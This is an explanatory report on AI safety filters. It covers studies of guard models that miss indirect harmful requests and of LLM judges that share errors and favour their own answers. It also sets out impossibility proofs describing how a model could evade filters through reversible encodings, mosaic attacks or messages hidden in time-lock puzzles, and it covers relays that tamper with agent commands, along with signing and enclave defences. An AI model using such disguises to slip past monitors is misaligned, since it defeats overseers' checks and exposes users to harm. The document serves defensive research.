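Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared seven filters with the model they guarded, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. Karne had a language model rewrite 647 harmful requests so that each had three versions with the same aim, ranging from indirect to blunt. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts.

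The table gives results for the indirect versions. Four of the filters read the text of the request, and the other three read Gemma's internal activity.

| Filter | What it reads | Flagged, of requests Gemma refused | Flagged, of requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |
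| Linear probe | Internal activity | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | Internal activity | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | Internal activity | 66% | 24% |

Every filter did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, which are the ones where a filter is needed. Karne attributes this to a shared tendency to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne altered Qwen3Guard's internal activity as if indirect requests had been blunt, without changing the text of the requests. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. An alteration calculated from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, which suggests that the guard was responding largely to the style of the wording.

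Combining filters helped little. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than independent filters would. Karne also looked at 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single filter missed 153 of them. All seven together missed 184 when the combination could flag no more than 1% of harmless prompts, because each filter then had to flag less.

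A shared base model doesn't seem to be the main cause. Karne repeated the test with a guarded model from Qwen3Guard's own family, Qwen3-32B. Qwen3Guard flagged refused requests 1.4 times as often as answered ones, compared with 2.1 times when it guarded Gemma. If the weakness were inherited from the family, the gap should have widened. But the other text guards' gaps narrowed too, so this comparison can't rule out a smaller effect from a shared base model.

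Karne's filters judged requests. Output filters might do better because they judge answers, which may state plainly what a request only implied. The requests were also all single messages in English.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) studied filters that check an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. A user could try to catch the altered command in case A at that point. The test set contained 1,119 actions, and a correct filter would have blocked 560 of them. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their errors had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2%. Solving the formula for *r* gives about 0.43, close to the invented value of 0.5 above.

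Yang couldn't determine how much of this came from shared training. Estimates of the share due to difficult cases ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. The study also compared filters with one another, not with the model that proposed the actions, so its results apply more directly to a stack of filters than to a filter and its model.

### Evidence from exam questions and judging

Researchers have also found shared errors in larger studies of language models outside safety filtering. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the larger leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices. On the smaller leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with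 33% for random choices. On the larger leaderboard, after allowing for other differences, two models that were both wrong agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture.

More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Buying a filter from a different company may therefore add less diversity as models improve. The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it can't be used in the joint-failure formula as *r*, which describes how often they are wrong together. Two filters that can only pass or block will always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong about a text.

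Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity between models as

(*observed agreement* − *expected agreement*) / (1 − *expected agreement*),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. They had nine models judge written answers from 39 others, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was the more accurate of the two, with 51% against 41%.

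Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. They note that similarity correlates with favourable judgement, but that they haven't shown it to be the cause. Both their study and the one by Kim and colleagues used questions with correct answers, so the results only suggest what might happen when a filter judges harm.

Models may also favour their own text. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that leading models could recognise their own answers and preferred them, and that the better a model recognised its answers, the more strongly it preferred them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) warns that a model acting as judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better.

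*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding who wrote the answers removed only about 8% of the bias. But *Play Favorites* (2025) found that while GPT and Claude judges favoured models from their own families, Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores.

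The evidence from safety grading is weaker still. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of judges grading models from their own family more leniently. An edited answer keeps most of the original model's wording, so a filter related to that model might be too lenient with the edit, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### When a different filter helps

A filter can still help when it shares weaknesses with the model it guards, partly because judging an answer can be easier than writing one. The filter doesn't have to satisfy the user, and it can look at the whole text once the model has finished. A narrow policy makes judging easier still, since a filter for chemical weapons needs to learn only a few distinctions well. If such a filter misses 1% of harmful answers, the model and filter can fail together on at most 1% of cases, however strongly their errors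 correlate. That limit holds only if the filter stays accurate on the answers people try to get past it.

Training a filter on human labels prevents it from inheriting weaknesses from a labelling model, but people who follow the same policy as that model will still miss whatever the policy omits. None of these experiments isolates the effect of human labels. There is more evidence about using different base models and different kinds of filter.

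Yang converts each joint failure rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. For two layers with the same miss rate *p*, this number is ln(*joint miss rate*)/ln(*p*). Pairs of judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers. Pairing judges from different companies added little protection. Pairs that included a judge from DeepSeek were equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4 layers, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for pairs from a single company.

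Combining a judge with a fixed set of 174 text-matching rules worked much better than combining two judges. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions they should have blocked, more than the 10.5% the judge missed. Yet together they missed only 1.3%, which is about the rate expected if their misses were independent and a quarter of the rate for the two judges together. This is the clearest evidence that using a different kind of filter can reduce how often both filters miss the same action.

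Yang's test detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but this does not establish that they were independent. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a separate collection about subjects they weren't designed to cover, such as cloud credentials. Nobody tried to adapt the actions to get past the filters, as an attacker who knew the rules could. In case A, a rule would help against the altered command only if somebody had anticipated that kind of change.

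Results for probes of a model's internal activity are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes seemed to detect different signals from separate classifiers, and that combining the two could protect better than either alone. But Karne's probes had some of the largest gaps between refused and answered requests. The two studies differ in subject matter and training data, and Anthropic's probes judged answers as well as requests. Still, a probe relies on the guarded model's representation of the text, so it has little to detect if the model represents a harmful request much as it represents a harmless one.

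Changing a guard's design may also help. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested a guard based on masked diffusion, a method that learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting text from left to right. This guard was less sensitive than several conventional guards to where the harmful part of a long prompt appeared. The result shows that the guards make different errors, but not how often a combination of them would fail.

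Developers can also reduce a shared weakness through further training. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three levels of wording. Among harmful indirect requests that the guard hadn't seen and that Gemma answered, the share it caught rose from 24% to 89%. But it also flagged 9.4% of harmless requests containing violent words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, up from 0.4% before the training. A further change to the training halved that rate, but the guard then caught fewer requests that used persuasion.

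### When the dispute is about values

Using more varied filters can reduce mistakes, but it can't settle a disagreement about what counts as a mistake. The miss rates *p* and *q* depend on labels that someone chose. If a filter passes the neutral sentence about Ukraine and flags the slanted one, both decisions are right by the developer's labels but wrong by those of the state in case B.

Adding a second filter trained on the developer's labels doesn't change this. The two filters would probably agree, but their agreement would come from the labels they share, so it wouldn't independently support the developer's view of the war. The same is true of two filters trained by the state. A filter can consistently apply one party's idea of good, but the other party has no reason to accept its judgments.

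Operators can change the policy of some filters. Karne, for example, ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard under the policy for Meta's Llama Guard. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes guard models in general as using categories that an operator can adapt to the setting. This lets a children's website and a medical service apply different standards, but it also lets a government use a filter to suppress criticism. The second use resembles the reversal in West and Aydin's alignment paradox, except that here the operator only needs to change the written policy.

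The problem is smaller where a provider and its users agree on what to block. Most users probably agree with the provider that a filter should block instructions for making a nerve agent, so the filter can be tested against labels that both accept. For political answers, a reader could run two filters with opposing policies and see where they disagree. That would point to contested sentences, but wouldn't show which side was right or whether anyone had edited the answer.

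## What do the impossibility proofs about filtering show?

Developers can reduce many of a filter's errors with better labels, more training or a second filter of a different kind. Two groups of researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no improvements of this kind could make a filter perfect. Both proofs concern text that has to get past the filter, which limits what they can show about an answer that someone edits afterwards.

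In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues consider a model that disguises a forbidden text by a rule the reader can undo. The filter receives only the disguised version, with no information about which rules the reader can undo. Any harmless-looking text could then be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that must stop every forbidden text has to block everything.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter with limited time rather than limited knowledge. A model could lock a harmful message in a puzzle that takes a long time to solve and hide the puzzle in ordinary-looking prose. A filter that has to finish before it could solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prose from harmless prose.

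### Judging what a program does

Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter by the set *P* of texts it permits:

*f*(*y*) = *y* if *y* is in *P*, and *f*(*y*) = *y*′ otherwise,

where *y*′ is a permitted replacement, such as a refusal. A semantic filter decides by meaning, for instance by forbidding instructions for a crime. A syntactic filter decides by the characters themselves, for instance by forbidding the words on a list.

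When the answer is a program, its meaning is what it does when it runs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can always determine correctly whether a given program has it. Such a problem is called undecidable. A program might do something harmful only after a long calculation ends, and no general method can determine in advance whether an arbitrary calculation will end. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no semantic filter can reliably recognise every malicious program.

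The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because it assumes a computer with unlimited memory and programs of any length. It also allows for a filter that classifies almost every program correctly, or one that blocks every program it can't verify, including some harmless ones. Still, malware detection shows how hard the task is in practice. A check on the developer's own computer in case A is difficult for the same reason, since it has to determine what a command would do.

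### Text that a reader can turn back

Their second result applies to answers of limited length. Let *g* be a reversible transformation, meaning that it gives each text a different disguise and that *g*⁻¹ recovers the original. Glukhov and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The model can apply any such *g* to its answer when the user describes it.
- If *y* is forbidden, then *g*(*y*) is also forbidden whenever the recipient knows *g*⁻¹, because the recipient can recover the content.

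If the filter can't know which transformations the recipient can reverse, *P* must either be empty or contain every text up to the length limit.

The simplest case of the proof needs only two texts. Suppose the filter permits *a* and forbids *b*, and let *g* swap *a* with *b* and leave every other text unchanged. Applying *g* twice restores the original text, so *g* is reversible. When the filter receives *a*, the text may be *g*(*b*), a transformed version of the forbidden text. By the second assumption, the filter must then forbid *a*, which contradicts what we supposed. The same argument applies to every other permitted text.

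The swap also exposes a weakness in the result. To reverse it, the recipient needs a rule that contains *b*, so they already have the forbidden text and learn nothing from the answer. A real attacker needs a transformation that works on texts they have never seen. Glukhov and colleagues accept this and explain that standard encryption could provide one. But encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, which a filter could block without decoding it.

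The model must also carry out the transformation correctly. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues noted that models often made arithmetic mistakes, although tools for running code could help.

A filter that reads the question as well as the answer might detect an instruction to disguise the answer. Anthropic's 2026 system is a filter of this kind, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result does not cover such filters. They also do not consider probes of a model's internal activity.

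### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

A user can also ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. Write a forbidden text *w* as

*w* = *A*(*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₖ),

where each piece *u* is permitted and *A* is the way the pieces fit together. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic attack and give the example of malicious software made from functions that each have an ordinary use. A filter that judges one conversation at a time never receives *w*. Reading the questions doesn't help much, because a request for a harmless function is usually harmless too.

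The user has to know *A*, and sometimes *A* contains nearly all of the forbidden information. For example, any forbidden text can be assembled from single letters, but a user who knows what order to put them in already has the text. The attack matters when the pieces contain work that the user couldn't have done, as in the experiments by Kaunismaa and colleagues.

Glukhov and colleagues consider the extreme case of a filter that permits only two answers. A cooperative model could still convey one bit by choosing between them. More generally, a filter that permits *k* different answers lets through at most log₂ *k* bits per answer, which is zero only if the filter always returns the same answer.

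A strict filter slows the user down. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 requests through the two-answer filter, which a provider could easily notice or limit. Glukhov and colleagues suggest a less extreme version in which the provider checks a list of answer templates in advance and permits nothing else, but they admit that this would make the model far less useful.

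### The time-lock puzzle

The conference version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) compares its result with that of Glukhov and colleagues, whose examples depend on undecidability or on a secret that the user shares with the model. A time-lock puzzle needs neither, because anyone can open it with enough computing.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced these puzzles in 1996 as a way to send a message "to the future". The puzzle is quick to make and slow to solve. Its maker picks two large secret primes *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *N*, and publishes *N* with a random starting number *r*. The solution is

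*r*^(2^*t*) mod *N*,

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. A solver squares *r*, keeps the remainder, and repeats this *t* times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are hardly faster than one. The maker has a shortcut. Knowing the primes, the maker can replace the huge exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

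For example, take *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 3 and *t* = 10, so that *N* = 77. A solver needs ten squarings to reach the solution, 4. The maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and then only has to calculate 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. Anyone can factor 77, but a real puzzle uses primes so large that nobody can recover them from *N* in practice.

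The security assumption is that nobody can take a large shortcut without the primes. More exactly, for some ε between 0 and 1, no practical algorithm with at most *t*^ε successive steps can reveal anything useful about the solution, however many processors it uses. Nobody has proved this, although decades of experience with the underlying mathematics support it. A quantum computer could break this puzzle, but researchers have built others on problems they expect to be hard for quantum computers.

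### The theorem about answers

The theorem uses a formal version of each part of the system:

- The model *M* takes a prompt and the tokens written so far and gives a probability for each possible next token. A random draw then picks the token. *M* must have enough variety in its answers to leave room for a puzzle.
- The filter is any algorithm that reads the prompt and answer and passes or flags the answer within a fixed number of steps. It has to pass *M*'s harmless answers.
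- The harmfulness measure *H* gives every text a number, with 0 for harmless texts and higher numbers for worse ones. It represents what the text eventually causes in the world. Neither the model nor the filter can consult it while running, though both may have learned from examples.
- The security parameter λ sets how hard the puzzle is.

For every suitable *M* and *H*, and a chosen set of harmful messages *m*, Ball and colleagues prove that there is another model *M*′ and another measure *H*′ with these properties:

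1. *M*′ can produce answers for each *m* that *H*′ almost always rates at least a fixed fraction as harmful as *H* rates *M*'s average answer to *m*.
2. *H*′ and *H* almost always agree about *M*'s ordinary answers.
3. If the puzzle is secure, any filter limited to 2^(ελ) steps flags the answers from *M*′ and the ordinary answers from *M* at almost the same rate.

"Almost" means that the exceptions have a negligible probability, one that eventually shrinks faster than 1/λ^*c* for any fixed power *c*. With *R* for the filter's recall on *M*′ and *F* for its false-positive rate on *M*, the third property becomes

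|*R* − *F*| ≤ a negligible amount.

As with edits that resemble ordinary answers, the filter catches the harmful text hardly more often than it flags harmless text by mistake.

#### How the proof works

A language model uses a string of random digits to choose its words partly by chance. *M*′ replaces these digits with a time-lock puzzle and a harmful message encrypted with the puzzle's solution, arranged so that the whole string looks random. Its output looks like *M*'s because *M*′ gives each word the same probability as *M* does, and the digits seem random to anyone who can't solve the puzzle.

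*H*′ recovers the digits from the prose, solves the puzzle, decrypts the message and rates the text by what the message contains. A filter may also be able to recover the digits, but it doesn't have enough time to solve the puzzle. If some filter could tell *M*′ from *M*, somebody could use it to tell the disguised puzzle from random digits, which the assumption rules out.

*M*′ only has to make the puzzle, which takes little computation, so the theorem holds even for a filter with more computing power than the model. In the paper's main theorem, which concerns prompts, the attacker hides a request in the prompt and the model has to solve the puzzle, so that theorem holds only if the filter is much weaker than the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that external filters are usually weaker because they have to be smaller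 and quicker than the model.

#### Who could open the puzzle?

In the formal theorem, solving the puzzle takes about 2^λ steps, which soon exceeds what any person or company could compute as λ grows. *H*′ can still return its rating because it is a mathematical function that nobody has to run. Ball and colleagues point out that a smaller *t* also works. The theorem then covers filters that run for at most *t*^ε steps, and a recipient who can run *t* steps can read the message.

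As an invented example, if ε were 0.5 and *t* were a trillion, the filter could take up to a million steps and still fail. The theorem establishes that some ε exists but doesn't give its value, so nobody can use it to calculate how many seconds a real filter would need. In the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues conclude that output filters can't prevent harm if they have less computing power than the people who receive the answers.

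### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem on prompts proves that for any model *M* there is some *M*′ that defeats the filter. But the proof builds *M*′ for that purpose, so it does not show that an attacker can break a particular model that its developer trained honestly. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, makes this point. The theorem on answers has the same form, and in that theorem the model itself is the adversary.

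The proof also constructs the harmfulness measure, *H*′, under which a text is harmful because of the message locked inside it, even though a person who reads it finds ordinary prose. Ball and colleagues agree that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise, and say their theorem is about harm that is hard to recognise. They imagine, for example, a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. That is a realistic problem, but the proof does not show that detecting it is as hard as solving a time-lock puzzle.

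Ball and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that *M*′ is contrived. An outside body that can't inspect models may want a filter guaranteed to work for all of them, and one counterexample defeats that guarantee. They also recall a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, in which attackers took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw that had once seemed artificial. A provider filtering its own model needs only a weaker guarantee, because it has some evidence about how that model behaves.

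The same distinction matters for a proposal by Bengio and colleagues (2025), in which one AI system suggests scientific experiments and a more powerful one checks that they are safe. Ball and colleagues object that even the more powerful system could miss dangerous suggestions. The theorem supports this objection only if the first system might behave like *M*′, which Bengio and colleagues want to prevent by design. Ball and colleagues reply that a system trustworthy enough to rule this out would hardly need a second one to check it.

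Some of the conclusions go further than the proofs. The 2026 version concludes that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. For prompts, the theorem rules out a guarantee from a filter much weaker than the model, but it doesn't show that an equally strong filter would be safe, and Marinov and Fitzgerald note that such a filter might also be open to attack. For answers, a filter can in theory fail even if it is more powerful than the model. Quanta Magazine writes that there will seemingly always be a way to break through, which is true of the worst case but not of every model.

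The theorem might not apply to a filter that rewords answers either. Recovering the hidden digits depends on the exact words, so a paraphrase would probably destroy the message. Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters that rewrite text covers only prompts. It shows that if a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, a hidden trigger can survive a filter that makes only those edits.

Their experiments provide little evidence about *M*′. They ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts through two older guard models, Llama Guard 2 and a small ShieldGemma, which were protecting three models that answer harmful questions. Multiplying their pass rates for prompts and answers suggests that both the prompt and the answer passed Llama Guard in 20% to 23% of attempts, and ShieldGemma in 66% to 71%. These figures include harmless answers and reflect ordinary mistakes by small filters. A follow-up attack by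 Fairoze and colleagues (2025) is closer to the theory because it got several commercial chatbots to act on requests hidden in a simple puzzle.

### When the recipient reverses the disguise

The relay in case A and the wrapper in case B don't need any of these techniques, because the provider's filter finishes before they edit the answer. Hiding the edit in a puzzle would also defeat its purpose, because a political slant has to be readable to persuade anyone and an altered command has to run.

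The proofs do apply when the recipient turns a passed answer back into a forbidden one. Suppose the model writes *y* = *g*(*w*) and the filter passes it. The recipient's edit is then the reversal, *e* = *g*⁻¹, and

*e*(*f*(*y*)) = *g*⁻¹(*g*(*w*)) = *w*.

This is a version of case C, in which the user wants something the provider would have blocked in plain form. Unlike value editing, which adds a slant that *y* lacked, this edit adds nothing, because all of *w* was already in *y*. The user therefore needs a model that will write the forbidden content in some form.

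A user who combines permitted outputs is also editing text after it has passed the filter. The outputs become harmful only when combined, and the provider's filter can't inspect the result.

### What an imperfect filter still costs an attacker

Glukhov and colleagues argue for treating the problem as one of computer security, where people routinely monitor users and restrict access to manage risks they can't eliminate. They don't conclude that providers should give up on filters, and they add that better detection can make a filter harder to bypass.

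The size of that benefit depends on how often attacks succeed. If each attempt works with probability *s*, independently of the others, an attacker needs 1/*s* attempts on average. Anthropic's 2025 prototype cut the success rate from about 14% to 0.5%, which would raise the average from about 7 attempts to 200. If the provider closed an account after three failures, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the account closed would fall from 36% to 1.5%.

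Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and can share a method that works. But once a method is known, companies can often block it by changing the filter, without retraining the whole model, according to Quanta Magazine. The sooner they block it, the less useful it is to attackers. Disguises and mosaics also take skill, so an imperfect filter may stop a casual user even if it only delays an expert.

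## Can a reader verify that an answer is the one the model gave?

If a provider signs its answers with a secret key, a reader's software can check whether a text came from whoever holds that key. The software can detect a change even when the edited text looks ordinary. Unlike an output filter, which judges whether a text is harmful, this check doesn't require a list of harms or a decision about which account of a war is right.

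### Why judging the content is not enough

Luo and colleagues tested what happens without such a check. They set up a relay that changed one command or code edit in an answer after the model had generated it. They used the relay with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and recorded whether anything on the user's side revealed the change.

One test used 12 real faults in Django, a toolkit for building websites, which gave 60 runs across the five models. The code failed a hidden security check in 69.0% of the tampered runs and 10.5% of the honest ones. It passed the ordinary tests a developer would rely on in 51.7% of the tampered runs and about 60% of the honest ones. The paper's introduction describes the 69.0% as cases "with public tests still passing", which can't be right, because only 51.7% of the tampered runs passed those tests. The result was clearer on APPS, a collection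 of programming exercises, where 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the tests contained the planted weakness.

The effect extended beyond code. On the Agent Security Bench, which gives agents tasks in ten fields, the altered command redirected the agent on an average of 89.1% of tasks across the five models, with a range of 61.9% to 99.4%. Prompt injection succeeded on at most 42.6% of tasks, but Luo and colleagues caution against comparing that figure directly with the 89.1%, because a relay doesn't have to persuade the model. The 89.1% therefore mainly shows that agents run the commands they receive.

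Luo and colleagues then applied seven existing defences to 353 altered exercises and 58 altered Django repairs. The best was a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable. With its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 30% of the altered exercises and 9% of the altered repairs. A classifier for prompt injection caught 2% of the exercises and 9% of the repairs, and the other five defences caught nothing. The altered code was valid and plausible, so the filters had little to detect. Some of the defences were also designed to stop prompt injection, so their failure here is unsurprising.

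A statistical test that compares batches of answers did better, flagging 54.2% of the tampered runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This weakens the paper's claim that nobody can distinguish tampered answers from honest ones afterwards. But the test needs many answers, so an agent can't use it to decide whether to run the next command.

The share of agents exposed to such changes is slightly unclear. The figure in the abstract is roughly 88%, but 23 of the 25 programs accept a relay, which is 92%.

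### Signing a command, step by step

Luo and colleagues propose a scheme called sign-c, in which a signing program sits in front of the model and a checking program runs beside the agent on the user's computer. The relay between them can still read what it needs to route the request. The idea comes from DKIM, an email standard that lets the sender's mail system sign a message before other servers pass it along.

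Let *q* be the user's request and *c* the part of the answer that the agent will carry out. The scheme works as follows:

1. **Reduce the answer to a standard form.** The signing program lists the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, tool name and settings, and adds the reason the model stopped writing. This standard form is written κ(*c*). A relay may harmlessly change the spacing or the order of the settings, and κ(*c*) stays the same.
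2. **Hash it together with the request.** A hash function *H* turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and nobody can in practice find two texts with the same one. The program assembles *b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩, where *s* identifies the session and *t* the turn in the conversation.
3. **Sign it.** The program uses its secret key to compute a signature σ on *b* and sends σ along with the answer.
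4. **Verify it.** The checking program recomputes *b* from the request it sent and the commands it received. It passes the commands to the agent only if σ is a valid signature on that *b*.
5. **Treat a missing signature as a failure.** Otherwise the relay could simply remove σ.

The signed data includes the session, turn and request so that a relay can't reuse a signed answer for a different request. For example, if the model correctly told an agent yesterday to delete a temporary folder, a relay could otherwise deliver the same signed command today in reply to something else. The checking program also signs each outgoing request, so the relay can't change the question and return a genuine answer to the altered version.

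For the last step, the checking program must already have a list of the providers that sign their answers and the public keys that verify them. It can fetch each provider's entry directly from that provider's website, or its developers can build the list into the program, as browser developers do for websites that must be contacted only over an encrypted connection. Neither approach works if the user downloads the program from the relay's operator, who could supply a different key.

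Under this scheme, a relay can still withhold an answer, but it can't replace one unnoticed. It also can't send the request to a different model unnoticed, because that model's answers won't carry the expected signature.

#### How well it worked

Sign-c rejected every tampered response. On AgentDojo, another set of agent tasks, it cut the attack's success rate with Claude Opus 4.6 from 74.6% to zero. Four defences that don't check where a response came from left the rate between 45.6% and 52.9%, and they also stopped agents from completing many legitimate tasks.

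The design almost guarantees the perfect detection rate, since any change to *c* that matters changes its hash. It was less certain that the scheme would accept genuine answers, but it rejected none of 694 genuine AgentDojo responses. If those responses were independent and typical, that result is still compatible with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 0.4%.

They may not be typical, however. The test covered relays that reorder fields or change the spacing, but not ones that reassemble a streamed answer or convert it from one company's format to another's, which is a common reason for using a relay. Delay seems unlikely to be an obstacle, because signing and checking added about 3 milliseconds to answers that typically took almost 18 seconds.

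Luo and colleagues ran the signing program on their own relay, which shows that the method works but not that any provider will adopt it. A signature made by the relay's operator would prove nothing about what the model wrote. The researchers suggest that a provider could add its signature to each response as one extra line of technical information and publish its key on its website. They reported the problem and a proposed fix to the developers of the relay software and to agent vendors, including Anthropic.

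### The unsigned explanation

Sign-c doesn't sign prose. In case A, where a relay changes a command sent to a coding agent, Sign-c protects the command but not the explanation that the developer reads, so any code the developer copies from the explanation is unprotected. Some agents also run code that appears in the body of an answer, and Luo and colleagues note that the standard form would have to cover that text for those agents.

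In case B, where a wrapper re-slants political answers, sign-c provides no protection. An answer about how the war in Ukraine began contains no tool calls, so its standard form is only an empty list and the reason the model stopped. That form is the same whether the text describes Putin as "initiating" an operation or being "provoked into" one. Both versions therefore have the same hash, and the original signature remains valid after the edit.

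Luo and colleagues left prose out of the signature because, when they included it, the checking program rejected every response that a relay had reformatted. This is reasonable for case A, since an agent rarely needs the exact wording of an explanation, but a reader in case B would need the signature to cover the prose.

### Signing the whole answer

In March 2026, *AEX* (Guan, 2026) had already proposed a way to sign the complete response. AEX converts the response into a standard form with fixed spacing and field order, hashes it, and signs the hash together with a hash of the request. Changing one word of prose makes the signature check fail.

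A streamed answer arrives in pieces, so AEX links them in a chain of hashes. Let *C*ᵢ be the *i*th piece. The starting value *h*₀ comes from the request, and each later value is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*i* ‖ *C*ᵢ)),

where ‖ means that the two items are joined together. Suppose an answer arrives as "do", "not" and "restart the server". If a relay drops the middle piece, every value from that point on changes, and the final value no longer matches the one the provider signed. The chain also reveals pieces that someone has added, reordered or cut from the end. A provider can sign intermediate values as well, so that software can trust the beginning of an answer before the rest arrives.

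AEX also allows honest editing. Suppose a company's relay removes customers' names from answers. The relay signs a receipt containing the hash of the answer it received, the hash of the answer it passed on, and a label for the policy it applied. The receipts form a chain from the provider's original answer to the final version. The reader's software accepts the result only if the reader trusts everyone who signed a receipt in the chain. Because the reader decides whose changes to accept, no one has to decide in general which changes are harmless.

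A receipt doesn't contain the original text or show that the edit was reasonable. The wrapper in case B could sign a receipt for its political edits under a label such as "style adjustments", and a reader who trusted the wrapper's key would see a valid chain. Even so, the reader would learn that the wrapper had changed the answer, which visitors to such a site can't find out today.

A user can mark signing as required, and a service that can't sign should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer. But that instruction also passes through the relay, which could remove it, so the reader's software still has to reject unsigned answers.

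There is less evidence for AEX than for sign-c. Guan built a prototype that used a simulator in place of the model. It passed all 60 automated tests, and checking an answer took about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. These tests show that developers can implement the protocol, but not how often it would reject honest answers from real relays. Any relay that changes the wording or splits a stream differently must issue receipts, so AEX depends on cooperation from honest relays as well as from the provider.

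### Sealing the relay

Both schemes need someone at the model's end to sign. In June 2026 Xie and colleagues proposed AEGIS, which requires no changes from providers. It puts the part of the relay that handles readable text into an enclave, a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. A remote user can also find out exactly which program an enclave is running.

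The relay's operator publishes the source code of that program. The user, or a coding agent acting for them, reads the code, compiles it and notes the compiled program's fingerprint. At the start of each session, a checking program on the user's laptop sends the enclave a random number. The enclave's hardware returns a signed statement containing the fingerprint of the running program, the random number, and a hash that ties the statement to this connection. The laptop sends the question only if all three match, because if it checked the relay after receiving an answer, it would already have revealed the question.

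The enclave then forwards the question to a provider on a fixed list and returns the answer, without changing either. The operator's ordinary machine still manages accounts and billing, but it handles only encrypted text. AEGIS therefore protects prose as well as commands, and it hides any passwords in the conversation from the operator. Signing an answer does not stop the relay from reading it, although sign-c has an optional encryption layer for that purpose.

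The user has to trust the code in the enclave, so Xie and colleagues kept it to 851 lines. To see whether someone could realistically review it, they planted ten flaws and asked two coding agents to look for them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. One of the flaws Codex missed let the operator's machine control which model the request named. The trial was small and the researchers chose the flaws themselves, so it is weak evidence of whether a review would catch flaws that a malicious author had tried to hide.

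AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, 2.0 milliseconds more than the same relay without an enclave. The delay grew to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request, such as one containing images. All 300 test requests to three commercial services succeeded.

A dishonest operator won't install AEGIS, but users can avoid relays that don't offer it. AEGIS can't convert answers between formats, because the enclave's program passes everything through unchanged. The operator can still see the size and timing of each encrypted piece, and Xie and colleagues cite work that reconstructed text from this kind of information. They also assume that the provider is honest and that nobody has compromised the enclave's hardware.

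#### A relay that may choose

Many users want a relay to pick a provider or switch when one fails. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes an enclave that can do this within rules the user sets. A user might require it to try provider A first and use provider B only if A times out. If the relay goes straight to B, the user's software rejects the result, even though the user has approved B as a provider.

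When the answer ends, the enclave signs a record of the providers it tried, the usage the provider reported, the expected charge, and a hash of the complete answer. The user can read the answer as it arrives, but Wang and Tian advise waiting for this record before doing anything irreversible. An agent could show its explanation immediately but hold back a command to delete a database until the record arrives.

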